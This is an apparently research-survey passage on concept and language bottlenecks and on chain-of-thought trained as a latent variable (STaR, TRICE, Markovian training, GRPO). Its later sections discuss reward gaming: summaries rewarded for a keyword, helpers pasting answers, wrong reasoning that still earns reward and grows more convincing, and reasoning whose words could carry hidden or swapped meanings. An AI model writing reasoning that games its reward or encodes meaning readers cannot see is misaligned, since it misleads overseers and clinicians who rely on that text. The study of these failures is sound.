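On the synthetic images, the task was to name an object's shape from concepts that carry little information about shape. The ordinary model was almost perfect, so nearly all of its success came from information outside the named concepts. The concepts alone support an accuracy of only about 25% or 30%. Almudévar and colleagues therefore argue that the loss of accuracy is not a defect, since the model still predicts the concepts about as well as before. On birds, concept accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%.

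The results on photographs are weaker. The penalty removed only a twentieth of the measured leakage on CIFAR-10 and about a third on birds, and it lowered accuracy by three or four points. The measure can also miss leakage. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, measured leakage was only 2.5%, but the model still named every shape correctly, so it must have used information that the measure did not capture.

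### Yes-or-no concepts

A simpler remedy is to round each score before the label predictor receives it. Both 0.91 and 0.97 become 1, so the kestrel and the osprey get the same score. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), models with graded scores did well on datasets whose concepts had no connection to the label, and rounding lowered their accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. Parisini and colleagues also found leakage scores close to zero for models that combine rounding with independent training.

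Rounding reduces accuracy by an amount similar to the added penalty. One of the rounding models that Almudévar and colleagues tested was right 75.5% of the time on birds, against 77.6% for graded scores, and 68.9% of the time on CIFAR-10, against 73.8%. On the two synthetic tasks, its accuracy fell to 24% and 30%, as it should have. Rounding also discards uncertainty. A beak half hidden by a branch might score 0.55, and the label predictor will treat it the same as one that scores 0.99.

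Rounding limits each concept to one bit, but a long list of concepts still holds many bits. Eight yes-or-no concepts have 256 possible patterns, enough to give each of 200 species its own. A label predictor trained on the concept predictor's outputs can learn to use patterns in their errors. Independent training prevents this because it trains the label predictor only on the true concept values, so rounding and independent training work best together.

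Even then, the names may not explain the result. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through a set of digit images and used the side each image fell on as a yes-or-no concept, meaningless to a person. With 100 of these concepts, a model could tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time, and 92% of the time when graded scores replaced the yes-or-no values. This is consistent with the near-zero leakage that Parisini and colleagues measured, because their scores compare a prediction with the recorded value of its concept and don't measure whether the concept's name explains why that value is useful.

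### Is some leakage worth keeping?

Most real lists of concepts are incomplete, and a model limited to an incomplete list will make mistakes that a leaky model avoids. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that designers should control leakage instead of eliminating it. He calls leakage benign if it supplies information the concepts lack and stays in a part of the representation that a person does not overwrite when correcting a concept.

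His main example is a bird model with 22 named attributes and 500 unnamed numbers beside them. During training, he also penalised the errors the model made when given the true values of the named attributes, which encouraged the label predictor to use them. The model identified the species 73.3% of the time, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained strict model, which had the same 22 attributes but no unnamed numbers. Correcting the named attributes still improved its predictions. For each species, he compared the five most heavily weighted inputs in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two training runs of the strict model did. Without the extra penalty, they shared 2.0.

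These results are good evidence that the model uses its named attributes in much the same way as a strict model does. They do not show what the 500 unnamed numbers contribute, and those numbers are the likely source of most of the 26-point gain. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model with too few concepts cannot fully explain its predictions either. This reply confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model chose that species. Twenty-two attributes cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species, but in a model without leakage they determine the output, even when it is wrong. A hospital that needs accurate grades may prefer the hybrid model, but an auditor who needs to know why a patient received a particular grade may not.

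### Concepts written by a language model

Collecting human labels for every concept is expensive. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) avoid this expense by asking GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, for the features that distinguish each class. They then delete phrases that are too long, too similar to one another or too close to a class name, since a concept that names the answer would explain nothing. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, replaces the human labeller. The concept predictor learns to give scores that rise and fall with CLIP's, and the researchers drop any concept for which the two sets of scores don't match well.

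On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, this left 4,505 concepts. That is too many for a reader to follow, so the label predictor uses only 25 to 35 for each category. Accuracy was 72.0%, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

*Language in a Bottle* presents a similar system called LaBo, which uses CLIP's scores directly. It keeps 50 phrases per class, choosing ones that fit few other classes and differ from one another. Across 11 datasets, LaBo averaged 85.7% accuracy with all the training images, compared with 87.4% for a classifier working directly on CLIP's image vectors. With one training image per class, LaBo led 63% to 52%.

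A language model can use the same kind of layer to predict a label or the next word from named concepts, such as a text's topic or tone. Classifying text this way raises the same problems as classifying images. Writing text is harder, because the next word depends on far more than a list of concepts can name. To write fluently, a concept bottleneck language model therefore also needs unnamed components, like those in Espinosa Zarlenga's bird model, which let information reach the prediction without passing through the named concepts.

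### Do the names matter?

Random text can work almost as well as such phrases. One common way to classify images with CLIP is to add a GPT-3 description to each class name and see which combination fits the image best. *Waffling around for Performance* (2023) replaced the descriptions with random words and strings of characters and got about the same accuracy. The class name remained in the prompt, so this result shows only that the descriptions added little to it. Yan and colleagues (2023) tested attributes on their own and found that large sets of random words worked almost as well as large sets written by a language model.

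LaBo's list of phrases is too long to act as much of a bottleneck. CLIP turns an image into a vector x of several hundred numbers and each phrase into a vector t of the same length. The phrase's score is the product x · t, which measures x along one direction. With enough phrases pointing in different directions, the scores together contain everything in x, and a label predictor that takes weighted sums of them can do whatever it could have done with x itself. LaBo uses 50 phrases for each of 200 bird species, which gives 10,000 scores, many times the length of x. It restricts the weights, so its predictor is not exactly equivalent to one that uses x directly.

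High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model uses its concepts as their names suggest. The names do help somewhat when examples are scarce. If LaBo picks each class's phrases at random from those GPT-3 wrote for that class, accuracy falls by 3.8 points with one training image per class, but by less than one point with the full training set. Even the randomly picked phrases describe the right class, so this comparison understates how much the phrases' meaning contributes.

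A direct check is to ask people whether a phrase fits the images that score highest for it. Annotators looked at the ten top-scoring images for each of LaBo's most important phrases and judged that, on average, the phrase described 14% of them. Low-resolution images in some of the datasets made their task harder, but some phrases would have failed at any resolution. For example, one of the three most heavily weighted phrases for the Arctic tern is "breeds in greenland, iceland, and northern russia", which is reasonable to say about the species but can't be seen in a photograph of the bird.

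## What happens when the bottleneck is free text?

A fixed list of phrases can describe only what its designers thought to include. Systems that write free text avoid this limit by composing a new description for each input. But no dataset records the one correct sentence for a photograph or a patient, so researchers cannot check the text as directly as they can check a concept score.

These systems have a writer, which produces the text, and a predictor, which computes the output from it. What a person can learn from the text depends on whether the predictor also receives other information about the input, and on whether the writer and predictor are trained together, which could lead them to use words in a way that nobody else does.

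### Searching for a description that works

In the system of Andreas and colleagues, the predictor learns to use descriptions before it meets a new task. It trains on thousands of tasks that come with descriptions, until f(x, w) gives the probability that image x fits description w. For a new task, a second network proposes candidate descriptions, and the system keeps the one with the lowest total error on the examples:

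w* = argmin over w of Σⱼ error(f(xⱼ, w), yⱼ)

The examples affect later answers only through w*, so for them the bottleneck is strict.

The researchers also tested the method on text editing. The system was given five words that a hidden rule had altered and had to apply the rule to a sixth. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 62% for the best method that did not work through a description. On a separate validation set, a single proposed description gave 66%, the same as that rival method, while choosing the best of 100 gave 80%, so the gain came from searching among descriptions. Descriptions written by people gave only 75%, perhaps because some people had written things like "I have no idea".

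The predictor does not change during the search, so the system cannot develop a new code. But the search favours any wording that works on the examples, whether or not it states the rule.

### Written concepts and written answers

Text Bottleneck Models are concept bottlenecks in which a language model writes the list of concepts. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) have a language model propose concepts, such as food quality in a restaurant review, and assign each text a category for each concept. A linear layer receives only these categories and uses a weighted sum of them to make a prediction. The system then uses the texts it got most wrong to propose more concepts. According to *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), each text takes several queries to GPT-4, which limited the method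 to about 250 texts per dataset.

*ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) fixes the questions but leaves the answers as free text. A language model reads 1,000 hospital admission notes and proposes questions that might help predict whether a patient in intensive care will die. The system keeps the top 50, and the language model answers them for every patient. A smaller language model then learns to predict death from the 50 answers alone.

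They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. For one family of models, the best AUC was 0.869 with the answers and 0.882 with the full notes, and for another it was 0.860 and 0.889. Using the answers gives a slightly lower AUC but lets a hospital see which information the predictor received. Even if the hospital left out a question about gender, a free-text answer about medical history could still reveal it.

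### An explanation beside the image

*Explanation Bottleneck Models* presents a system that writes a sentence about each photograph. It starts from BLIP, a network that writes captions. A visual encoder turns the photograph into vectors, a text decoder writes the explanation, and a classifier predicts the label. The training data contain labels but no explanations, so training minimises

label error + λ · (−log p(e_ref | x))

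Here e_ref is the caption that a frozen copy of the original captioner writes for photograph x, and λ is 0.1. The second term, called explanation distillation, approximates a KL penalty. It keeps e_ref likely under the new decoder, so that the decoder does not lose its ability to write.

The first term has to improve the wording too, which raises a technical problem. Training works by calculating how a slight change in the decoder would change the label error. A slight change usually leaves the chosen words the same, so there is nothing to calculate. The researchers therefore use Gumbel-softmax sampling, which replaces each chosen word with a blend of the whole vocabulary, weighted by

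softmax((log p + g) / τ)

where p is the decoder's probability for each word, g is random noise and τ is a temperature. A high temperature spreads the weight over many words, and a low one puts nearly all of it on a single word. The temperature starts at 10 and falls during training. The blends can carry graded information, like the scores in a concept bottleneck, but after training the classifier receives ordinary words.

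When the researchers removed the distillation term, the text became repetitive. The model wrote "when" over and over for a photograph of a lynx, and a row of 2s for a flycatcher. The table shows how often each version chose the correct label.

| | Aircraft | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 77.9% | 83.5% | 65.2% |
| Frozen captioner, trained classifier | 45.2% | 68.0% | 56.0% |
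| Full system without distillation | 70.8% | 61.9% | 66.6% |
| Full system | 74.1% | 81.0% | 67.8% |

The collapse lowered performance by 19 points on birds but only about one on ImageNet, where the system that wrote gibberish still beat the ordinary network. The classifier has a side path to the image through cross-attention, which lets it draw on the image vectors as it processes the text. This is a simpler explanation than the gibberish being a code, though that is also possible.

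Much of the system's accuracy depends on the side path. With BLIP, a version whose classifier receives only the text scored 18.3% on ImageNet, compared with 67.8% for the main version. The trained system's explanation for the lynx begins "Furry feline walking in the woods at night", which would fit a house cat equally well, so the classifier needs the image to tell them apart.

Replacing BLIP with LLaVA, a larger vision-language model, almost removed the gap. Across three versions of LLaVA, the text-only classifier scored between 71.4% and 73.7%, and the classifier with image access between 73.0% and 74.4%. Text can therefore be sufficient for this task if a good enough model writes it. This may be because a stronger model can name the animal in its description. A sentence containing the word "lynx" would be enough for the classifier without explaining how the model recognised a lynx.

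The researchers also replaced the explanations in the BLIP version on the bird photographs. Random words lowered accuracy from 81.0% to 44.4%, and descriptions written by people raised it to 82.2%. They conclude that the prediction depends largely on the content of the explanation. The drop with random words shows that the text affects the output. But 44.4% is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing among 200 species, so the model can often identify the bird from the image without a usable explanation. Random words may also have disrupted the classifier, so a fluent description of a different species would have been a better test.

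More recent systems also let information bypass the text. *RASPER* (2026) trains a model to summarise clinical notes and rewards it according to how well a predictor forecasts the patient's outcome. The predictor receives the structured medical record along with the summary, so a person who reads only the summary sees just part of the basis for the forecast.

### A summary as the only input

In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, the predictor receives information about a student's past answers only through a text summary, S. The writer produces S from those answers, and the predictor uses it to estimate p(correct | q, S), the probability that the student will get question q right. The same summary has to support predictions for many questions, including some that were not in the writer's input.

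The researchers first tested the predictor on simulated students whose skills and misconceptions they had set. For example, a student might fail every problem involving the number 6. GPT-4o predicted 98% of answers correctly when given a true description of the student, 80% when given a summary that GPT-4o had written from the student's answers, and 85% when given those answers directly. So most of the difficulty is in working out the student's misconceptions, not in using a description of them.

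To improve the writer, they used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The writer produces several summaries of the same student, and each earns a reward r, the predictor's accuracy on 20 new questions. Training makes a summary more or less likely in proportion to its advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

With the predictor frozen, the reward raised accuracy from 74% to 82% for students with at least three misconceptions. A GPT-5 judge also found that the summaries became more specific and matched the students' true skills better. But the writer did not get significantly better at detecting misconceptions, which a teacher might value most, and it did not invent fewer of them.

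In another experiment, the researchers rewarded summaries for containing the word "misconception". The share that contained it rose from under 80% to over 95% within a few training steps. The reward did not depend on whether the student had the misconception described, so a teacher could not take the word as evidence that the student had one.

*TimeSRL* applies the same wiring to mental health. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSRL*, give a language model 14 days of data from phones and wearable devices, including sleep, movement and phone use. The model writes a summary, and then the same model predicts a questionnaire score for anxiety or depression, from 0 to 6, using only the summary. If p is the predicted score and y is the true one, the reward is

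r = exp(−(p − y)² / 2σ²), with σ = 1.2

A prediction off by one point gets a reward of 0.71, and one off by three gets 0.04. GRPO trains both stages together, with a KL penalty to keep the language fluent.

On groups of people it had not trained on, the system had an average error of 1.24 points for anxiety and 1.22 for depression. The best earlier methods that did not use language models had errors of 1.28 and 1.26. The researchers also tested the summary and the training separately. These are the average errors for anxiety:

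| | Predicting directly | Predicting through a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.19 | 3.42 |
| After training | 1.34 | 1.24 |

Before training, the summary made predictions much worse. After training, it helped a little, but training the model to predict directly had already achieved most of the improvement.

In one example, a person with a true anxiety score of 1 slept only 2.3 hours one night. The untrained model's summary emphasised isolation and disrupted sleep, and the predicted score was 6. The trained model's summary described that night as an exception in a fairly stable fortnight, and the predicted score was 1. The second summary seems more balanced, but a reassuring tone that led the second stage to predict a low score would have earned the same reward for this person. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a readable summary need not be faithful, and they did not systematically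 check what the summaries said.

### Hiding the question from the answering step

The same approach can make a chain of thought the bottleneck. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) give a model the question while it writes its reasoning, then remove the question and have the model answer from the reasoning text alone. "Markovian" means that the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the text. The model processes that text afresh, so it cannot use activations left over from reading the question.

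The reward for a chain of thought z is

R = ln p(answer | z) − ln p₀(answer | z₀)

where p₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and z₀ is the reasoning that this copy writes for the same question. Reasoning earns a high reward if it makes the correct answer more likely than the original model's reasoning did. Training changes the model both as a writer and as a predictor. A KL penalty keeps its reasoning close to the original model's style, and a length limit of 50 to 150 tokens forces it to be brief.

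The researchers compared this with the same training when the question stays visible. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

| | Before training | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Simpler word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Science questions (ARC) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
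| General knowledge (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Average | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

Hiding the question lowered scores by less than four points on average, but by 13 on general knowledge. The length limit probably explains some of the trained model's large gains over the untrained model. In one example, the untrained model set up an equation about the weights of two frogs but ran out of tokens before solving it, while the trained model finished the calculation.

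The researchers then deleted or garbled parts of the reasoning. On science questions, this lowered accuracy by 25 points more when the question was hidden than when it was visible. The average difference across the five tasks was nine points. A difference is expected, because a model that cannot see the question has only the reasoning to use. On addition, however, garbling a fifth of the characters eliminated about half of the correct answers in both models, so the model that could see the question was also relying on its written working.

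### Can other models use the text?

A model that trains as both writer and predictor could develop a code of its own. Viteri and colleagues looked for one by giving Llama's reasoning on the word problems to Mistral, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2. As training made the reasoning more useful to Llama, it also became more useful to the other three models. The researchers argue that GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, could not decode a sophisticated hidden message.

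This is good evidence against a code that only Llama can use. It is weaker evidence that the steps explain the answer, because the reasoning about the frogs ends by stating that the difference is 108 pounds. Another model can copy that number without following the calculation.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, wrote at most 50 tokens of notes, and predicted the next 100 tokens from the notes alone. It could not write the answer in its notes because it had not yet seen the continuation. For an article on cell death, the untrained model commented generally on the technical style, while the trained model briefly summarized the biology. Mistral's notes also became more useful to Llama as training went on, which suggests that they conveyed information about the article without relying on a code that only Mistral could understand.

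Even so, the researchers claim only that the text is sufficient for the answer. The model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification that happens to be correct. This is unlikely for adding 15 numbers, which the model could almost never do before training, but more plausible for a science question whose answer it already knows. The researchers did not test whether people understand the reasoning correctly.

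### What closing the side path leaves open

Closing the side path makes the text causally necessary, because without the text the predictor has no information about the particular input and can only rely on general patterns. But the predictor doesn't have to use the words in their ordinary sense, as the comma-counting classifier showed, so it also matters whether the predictor is trained together with the writer.

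| System | Route around the text | Predictor learns with the writer? |
|---|---|---|
| Latent-language learning | None for the examples | No |
| Explanation Bottleneck Models | Image vectors | Yes |
| Language Bottleneck Models, writer training | None | No |
| *TimeSRL* | None | Yes, as the same model |
| Markovian training | None | Yes, as the same model |

A frozen predictor cannot learn a new code, but the writer can still learn to exploit its quirks. For example, if hesitant summaries lead the predictor to forecast poor results, the writer can earn rewards by adjusting its tone instead of describing the student's errors. If the writer and predictor are trained together, the word "volatile" in a summary of someone's sleep could come to mean a high anxiety score, whatever the sleep data show, and a KL penalty might not prevent this.

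Editing the text by hand tests more directly whether the predictor uses its ordinary meaning. *Language Bottleneck Models* removed every question on one arithmetic skill from a student's record, then added a sentence to the summary stating whether the student had mastered that skill. Accuracy rose from 74.9% to 79.1%, so the predictor, GPT-4o without fine-tuning, was using the sentence at least partly in its ordinary sense. The same test would be more informative on a predictor trained together with the model that writes the summaries. Fan and colleagues suggest that clinicians could correct a *TimeSRL* summary before the model predicts a score from it, but they have not tested whether the score would change as the clinician intended.

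## How is a chain of thought trained as a latent variable?

Viteri and colleagues rewarded reasoning that made the known answer more likely, so nobody had to write sample reasoning for the model to copy. Other methods that train a chain of thought as a latent variable work the same way, with the model filling in the rationale z between a question x and its answer y.

### The objective

A model can reach the same answer through many different rationales. Its total probability of giving the answer y is a sum over all of them:

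p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The first factor, the probability of writing z, is called the prior. Training adjusts the model to raise log p(y | x), averaged over the training questions.

Suppose a model must choose which of five tools would tighten a screw, and it always writes one of two rationales. One is "people keep tools in a garage", which leaves it to guess among the five. The other is "a screwdriver fits the slot in a screw", which usually leads to the right answer.

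| Rationale | Prior | Chance of right answer | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garage | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Slot | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.41 | 1 |

The model is right 41% of the time. The last column is the posterior, p(z | x, y), the probability that the model wrote z given that it reached the right answer. It equals the product divided by the total.

The posterior matters because it determines what the model learns. Training follows the gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the objective fastest. Since ∇f = f · ∇log f for any positive function f,

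∇log p(y | x) = Σ_z ∇p(z, y | x) / p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x, y) · ∇log p(z, y | x)

where p(z, y | x) is the product of the two factors. The model therefore trains on every rationale, followed by the right answer, in proportion to its posterior. This pulls the model's habits towards the posterior, so the slot rationale becomes more common and the garage rationale less so. If the model matched the posterior exactly, it would write the slot rationale 66% of the time, and its chance of being right would rise from 0.41 to 0.66. A second round would reduce the garage rationale to 10% and raise the chance to 0.83.

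The posterior divided by the prior is p(y | x, z) / p(y | x), which depends on the rationale z only through how likely it makes the answer y. Training therefore makes a rationale more probable if it leads to the right answer more often than the model's rationales do on average, and less probable otherwise.

A real model can write too many rationales to sum over all of them. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* explains why sampling rationales from the posterior is also hard. A language model can easily compute the probability of a complete text containing a question, a rationale and an answer. But it writes from left to right, and to sample from the posterior it would have to choose each word of the rationale in light of an answer that comes later.

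### Sampling rationales that lead to the answer

The simplest solution is to sample rationales from the model and keep the ones that lead to the right answer. In 100 attempts at the screw question, the model would write the garage rationale 70 times and be right 14 times, and write the slot rationale 30 times and be right 27 times. The slot rationale would make up 27 of the 41 rationales kept, or 66%, which matches its posterior probability.

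In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) built a training loop on this filter. They showed the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J a few examples of reasoning and asked it to solve thousands of problems. They then trained the original model on the rationales that had led to correct answers and used the new model to produce the next batch. When the model got a question wrong, they revealed the answer, asked for a rationale that led to it, and removed the hint before training. On a commonsense test, accuracy reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for the same model trained to answer directly and 73.0% for a version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger. On grade-school word problems, accuracy was 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for the model trained to answer directly.

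STaR makes one attempt per question each round, using the words the model considers most likely, so it samples the posterior only roughly. Questions that the model keeps getting wrong also contribute nothing. Phan and colleagues address both problems with TRICE, a method that stores one rationale for each training question. At every step, the model writes a new rationale for a question, which replaces the stored one only if it leads to the right answer. The model then trains on whichever correct rationale is stored. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that make a series of random changes so that, in the long run, the results follow the desired distribution.

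Random samples make the training signal noisy. TRICE reduces the noise with a control variate, a quantity that averages zero and so can be subtracted without changing the target. The method subtracts β times the update for the new attempt from the update for the stored rationale, where β is roughly the share of new attempts that succeed. If β is 0.9 and the new attempt is right, the two updates are the same, so only a tenth remains after the subtraction. If the new attempt is wrong, the subtraction makes it less likely in future, so the model also learns from its failures. The updates become small once the model is usually right.

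The researchers tested these methods on 27 difficult reasoning tasks and on grade-school word problems, using PaLM 2-M, a medium-sized Google model. They trained only a set of vectors placed before the question and left the model's weights unchanged.

| Method | 27 reasoning tasks | Word problems |
|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Filtering several fresh attempts | 64.6% | 77.9% |
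| TRICE without control variate | 67.8% | 72.8% |
| TRICE with control variate | 72.8% | 74.7% |

STaR never found a working rationale for about a fifth of the training word problems, while TRICE failed on about 1%. But filtering fresh attempts did better than TRICE on the word problems, although it learned more slowly. Training on rationales written by people gave 58.6% on the word problems, which filtering and TRICE both beat but STaR did not. Phan and colleagues suggest that most of the effort in training on human rationales may go into imitating their style instead of their substance.

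*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* trains a separate copy of the language model to sample from the posterior. This is called amortised inference because the computation needed to find good rationales is done during training, so sampling afterwards is fast. The method uses a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which learns to produce each text with probability proportional to its reward. The reward for a rationale is the probability that the original language model assigns to the question, rationale and answer together.

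Ordinary reinforcement learning would favour the rationale with the highest reward. For the screw question, it would learn to write the slot rationale every time, while a GFlowNet would learn to write it 66% of the time. Keeping several lines of reasoning can help a model answer new questions. With ten labelled examples, the GFlowNet method was 10.9 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning at judging whether a sentence from a review was subjective.

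### Rationales for ordinary text

*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) uses the next few words of a web page as y, instead of the answer to a question. After each word, the model writes several short thoughts. The reward for a thought is the log-probability of the true next words given that thought, minus the log of their average probability across all the thoughts at that point. A small extra network, the mixing head, sets how much the thought influences the prediction.

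The researchers trained Mistral 7B on mathematical web pages this way. Its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on grade-school word problems and from 36.3% to 47.2% on commonsense questions, without training on the test questions. The thoughts made little difference to the model's predictions of most words but helped more with difficult ones, such as the name of a theorem or the start of the next step in a proof.

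### A helper that has seen the answer

Variational methods replace the posterior with an approximation that a helper model learns. The helper, q(z | x, y), reads both the question and the answer and writes a rationale. For any helper, the following inequality, the evidence lower bound, holds:

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ p(z | x))

The first term is large when the helper's rationales lead the main model to the right answer. The second penalizes rationales that the main model would be unlikely to write without seeing the answer. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The two sides are equal when the helper matches the posterior. For the screw question, a helper that chose each rationale half the time would give a bound of −0.94, while the true value, ln 0.41, is −0.89.

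A helper that knows the answer can copy it. Phan and colleagues tried a related method and found that the rationales sometimes shrank to nothing. When they prevented this, the helper learned to imitate the model's usual reasoning until the last line, then paste in the correct answer regardless of what came before. The KL divergence between the helper's text and the model's was only 0.6 nats (natural-log units) over the reasoning, but 42.5 nats over the final answer.

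In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk by training the helper on rationales that the model wrote without seeing the answer, giving more weight to those that more often led to it. The helper then wrote new rationales, and the researchers trained the final model on the best ones and the original examples. After this training, the open model Qwen3-4B averaged 55.7% on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 51.4% after training on the original examples alone. When the helper could not see the answer, the average was 48.2%.

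Sampling many rationales can also improve answers after training. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) samples several rationales and picks the answer with the highest estimated total probability. If a system shows the user only one of them, that rationale cannot fully explain the choice, because the others also affected the estimate.

Mathematically, z need not consist of words. *ReGuLaR* (2026) uses a variational objective to train internal reasoning states that replace the written chain. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) combines a written trace with a latent vector. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), a successor to Quiet-STaR, ends by training the model to predict the next word without writing any thoughts.

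### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Developers now usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. In the simplest version, the model attempts each question several times and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its average reward on a question is p(y | x), the same sum over rationales as before, and the gradient is

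∇p(y | x) = p(y | x) · ∇log p(y | x)

For any single question, reinforcement learning therefore updates the model in the same direction as the latent-variable objective, but it weights questions differently. Zhou and colleagues show that this also holds for GRPO, the method *Language Bottleneck Models* used to reward summaries. GRPO multiplies the gradient of the latent-variable objective by √(p / (1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The table compares the weights.

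| Success rate on the question | Likelihood | Average reward | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 3.00 |

Both forms of reinforcement learning give little weight to questions that the model rarely gets right. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects this by dividing the summed updates from successful attempts by the number of successes instead of the number of attempts. With one attempt per question, this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and with more attempts it gets closer to the likelihood objective. On mathematics problems, models trained this way used repeated attempts at test time up to 20 times more efficiently than models trained with GRPO, when a perfect checker picked out the correct attempts. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends the method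 to graded rewards, such as how much faster a rewritten program runs, by maximising the log-probability of beating a randomly chosen score.

These corrections change which questions the model learns from but place no new conditions on the reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer therefore shares any weakness of the latent-variable objective that concerns the text of z.

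### Wrong reasoning that earns the reward

One such weakness is that the objective can reinforce a wrong rationale. The garage rationale has nothing to do with the question, but it makes up 34% of the successful attempts because guessing is right one time in five. Repeated training would gradually remove it, since the slot rationale leads to the right answer more often. But training would strengthen "hammers tighten screws, so the answer is the screwdriver" even more than the slot rationale, because it always leads to the right answer, even though its claim is false and its conclusion does not follow.

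Zelikman and colleagues found real examples in STaR's output. One question asks where Billy might have been while he drank coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France, and the answer key says a train station. The model wrote, "The airport is a place where people can wait for flights", then concluded that the answer was the train station. This version of the model was given hints during training and seems to have learned that the hinted answer was always right. Other rationales were true but irrelevant, or just stated the answer.

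The filter works better when the answer is harder to guess. When STaR's model added long numbers, a mistake in the working almost always produced a wrong total, so the filter caught it. More bad reasoning gets through on multiple-choice questions, and more still on yes-or-no questions. Making the model's word choices more random also led to more right answers from wrong reasoning. Training on those rationales stopped the model from improving and turned its working for addition problems into meaningless text. Phan and colleagues also saw right answers with wrong reasoning, but their model still improved on most tasks, perhaps because it was stronger to begin with. They did not formally assess the quality of the reasoning.

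One cannot rely on readers to notice, either. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after STaR training. They were 30% more likely to prefer the rationale written after training over the one written before, and 74% more likely to prefer it over one written by a person. Some of the human rationales were very poor, and the comparison measured only plausibility. Still, the result shows that training on correct answers can make text more convincing without directly rewarding it for being convincing.

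### Swapping the strings

Even if every rationale led to the right answer for a good reason, the objective would not determine what the words mean. Suppose someone pairs up all possible strings and swaps the members of each pair, so that s(z) is the partner of z. Now imagine a second model that writes z whenever the first would have written s(z), and responds to z as the first would have responded to s(z):

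p′(z | x) = p(s(z) | x) and p′(y | x, z) = p(y | x, s(z))

The second model's probability of giving the answer y is

Σ_z p(s(z) | x) · p(y | x, s(z)) = Σ_w p(w | x) · p(y | x, w) = p(y | x)

As z runs through every string, w = s(z) does too, so the sum contains the same terms in a different order. The two models therefore have the same likelihood on every question, and no amount of question-and-answer data can distinguish them.

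For the screw question, the slot rationale might be swapped with "herons nest in March". The second model would write the heron sentence 30% of the time, and after writing it would choose the screwdriver with probability 0.9. It would still be right 41% of the time overall, and the posterior of the heron sentence would be 0.66. Swapping "the patient is stable" with "the patient is getting worse" would be more harmful. Both sentences would still read as normal English, but a doctor would learn the opposite of what the model used them to convey.

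The argument assumes that training can change both how the model writes and how it interprets what it has written. If the interpretation is fixed, some swaps become impossible. Phan and colleagues, for example, use a fixed rule to read the answer from the last line of the rationale, so that line has to keep its meaning. The objective still doesn't determine what the earlier steps mean, so something else has to favour ordinary English there.

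One candidate is a KL penalty, since its reference model has not undergone the swap. If the heron sentence is a thousand times less likely than the slot rationale under the reference model, switching to it adds ln 1000, or about 6.9, to the unweighted penalty each time the model writes it. The GFlowNet reward has a similar effect as long as the language model that scores the rationales stays fixed, because unlikely text earns a lower reward. But if the reference model assigns two sentences the same probability, swapping them does not change the penalty, even if one is true and the other is false.

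Limits on what the model can learn also exclude most swaps. A random pairing of all possible texts would be far too large for any network to store. The model also has to compute its answer from its own text, and a running total is more useful for adding 15 numbers than an unrelated sentence. The model could still learn simple, regular changes, such as replacing one word with another or adding a comma to mark a class.

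### Is ordinary meaning the cheapest code?

One could reply that pretraining, the initial training on vast amounts of human text, has already solved the problem. The model starts out using words in roughly their ordinary sense, in both writing and reading. The heron sentence would not help it predict the answer at first, so training would make that sentence less likely before it could acquire a new meaning. English is therefore the easiest code to learn, because it works from the start, while a new code requires the model's writing and interpretation to change together.

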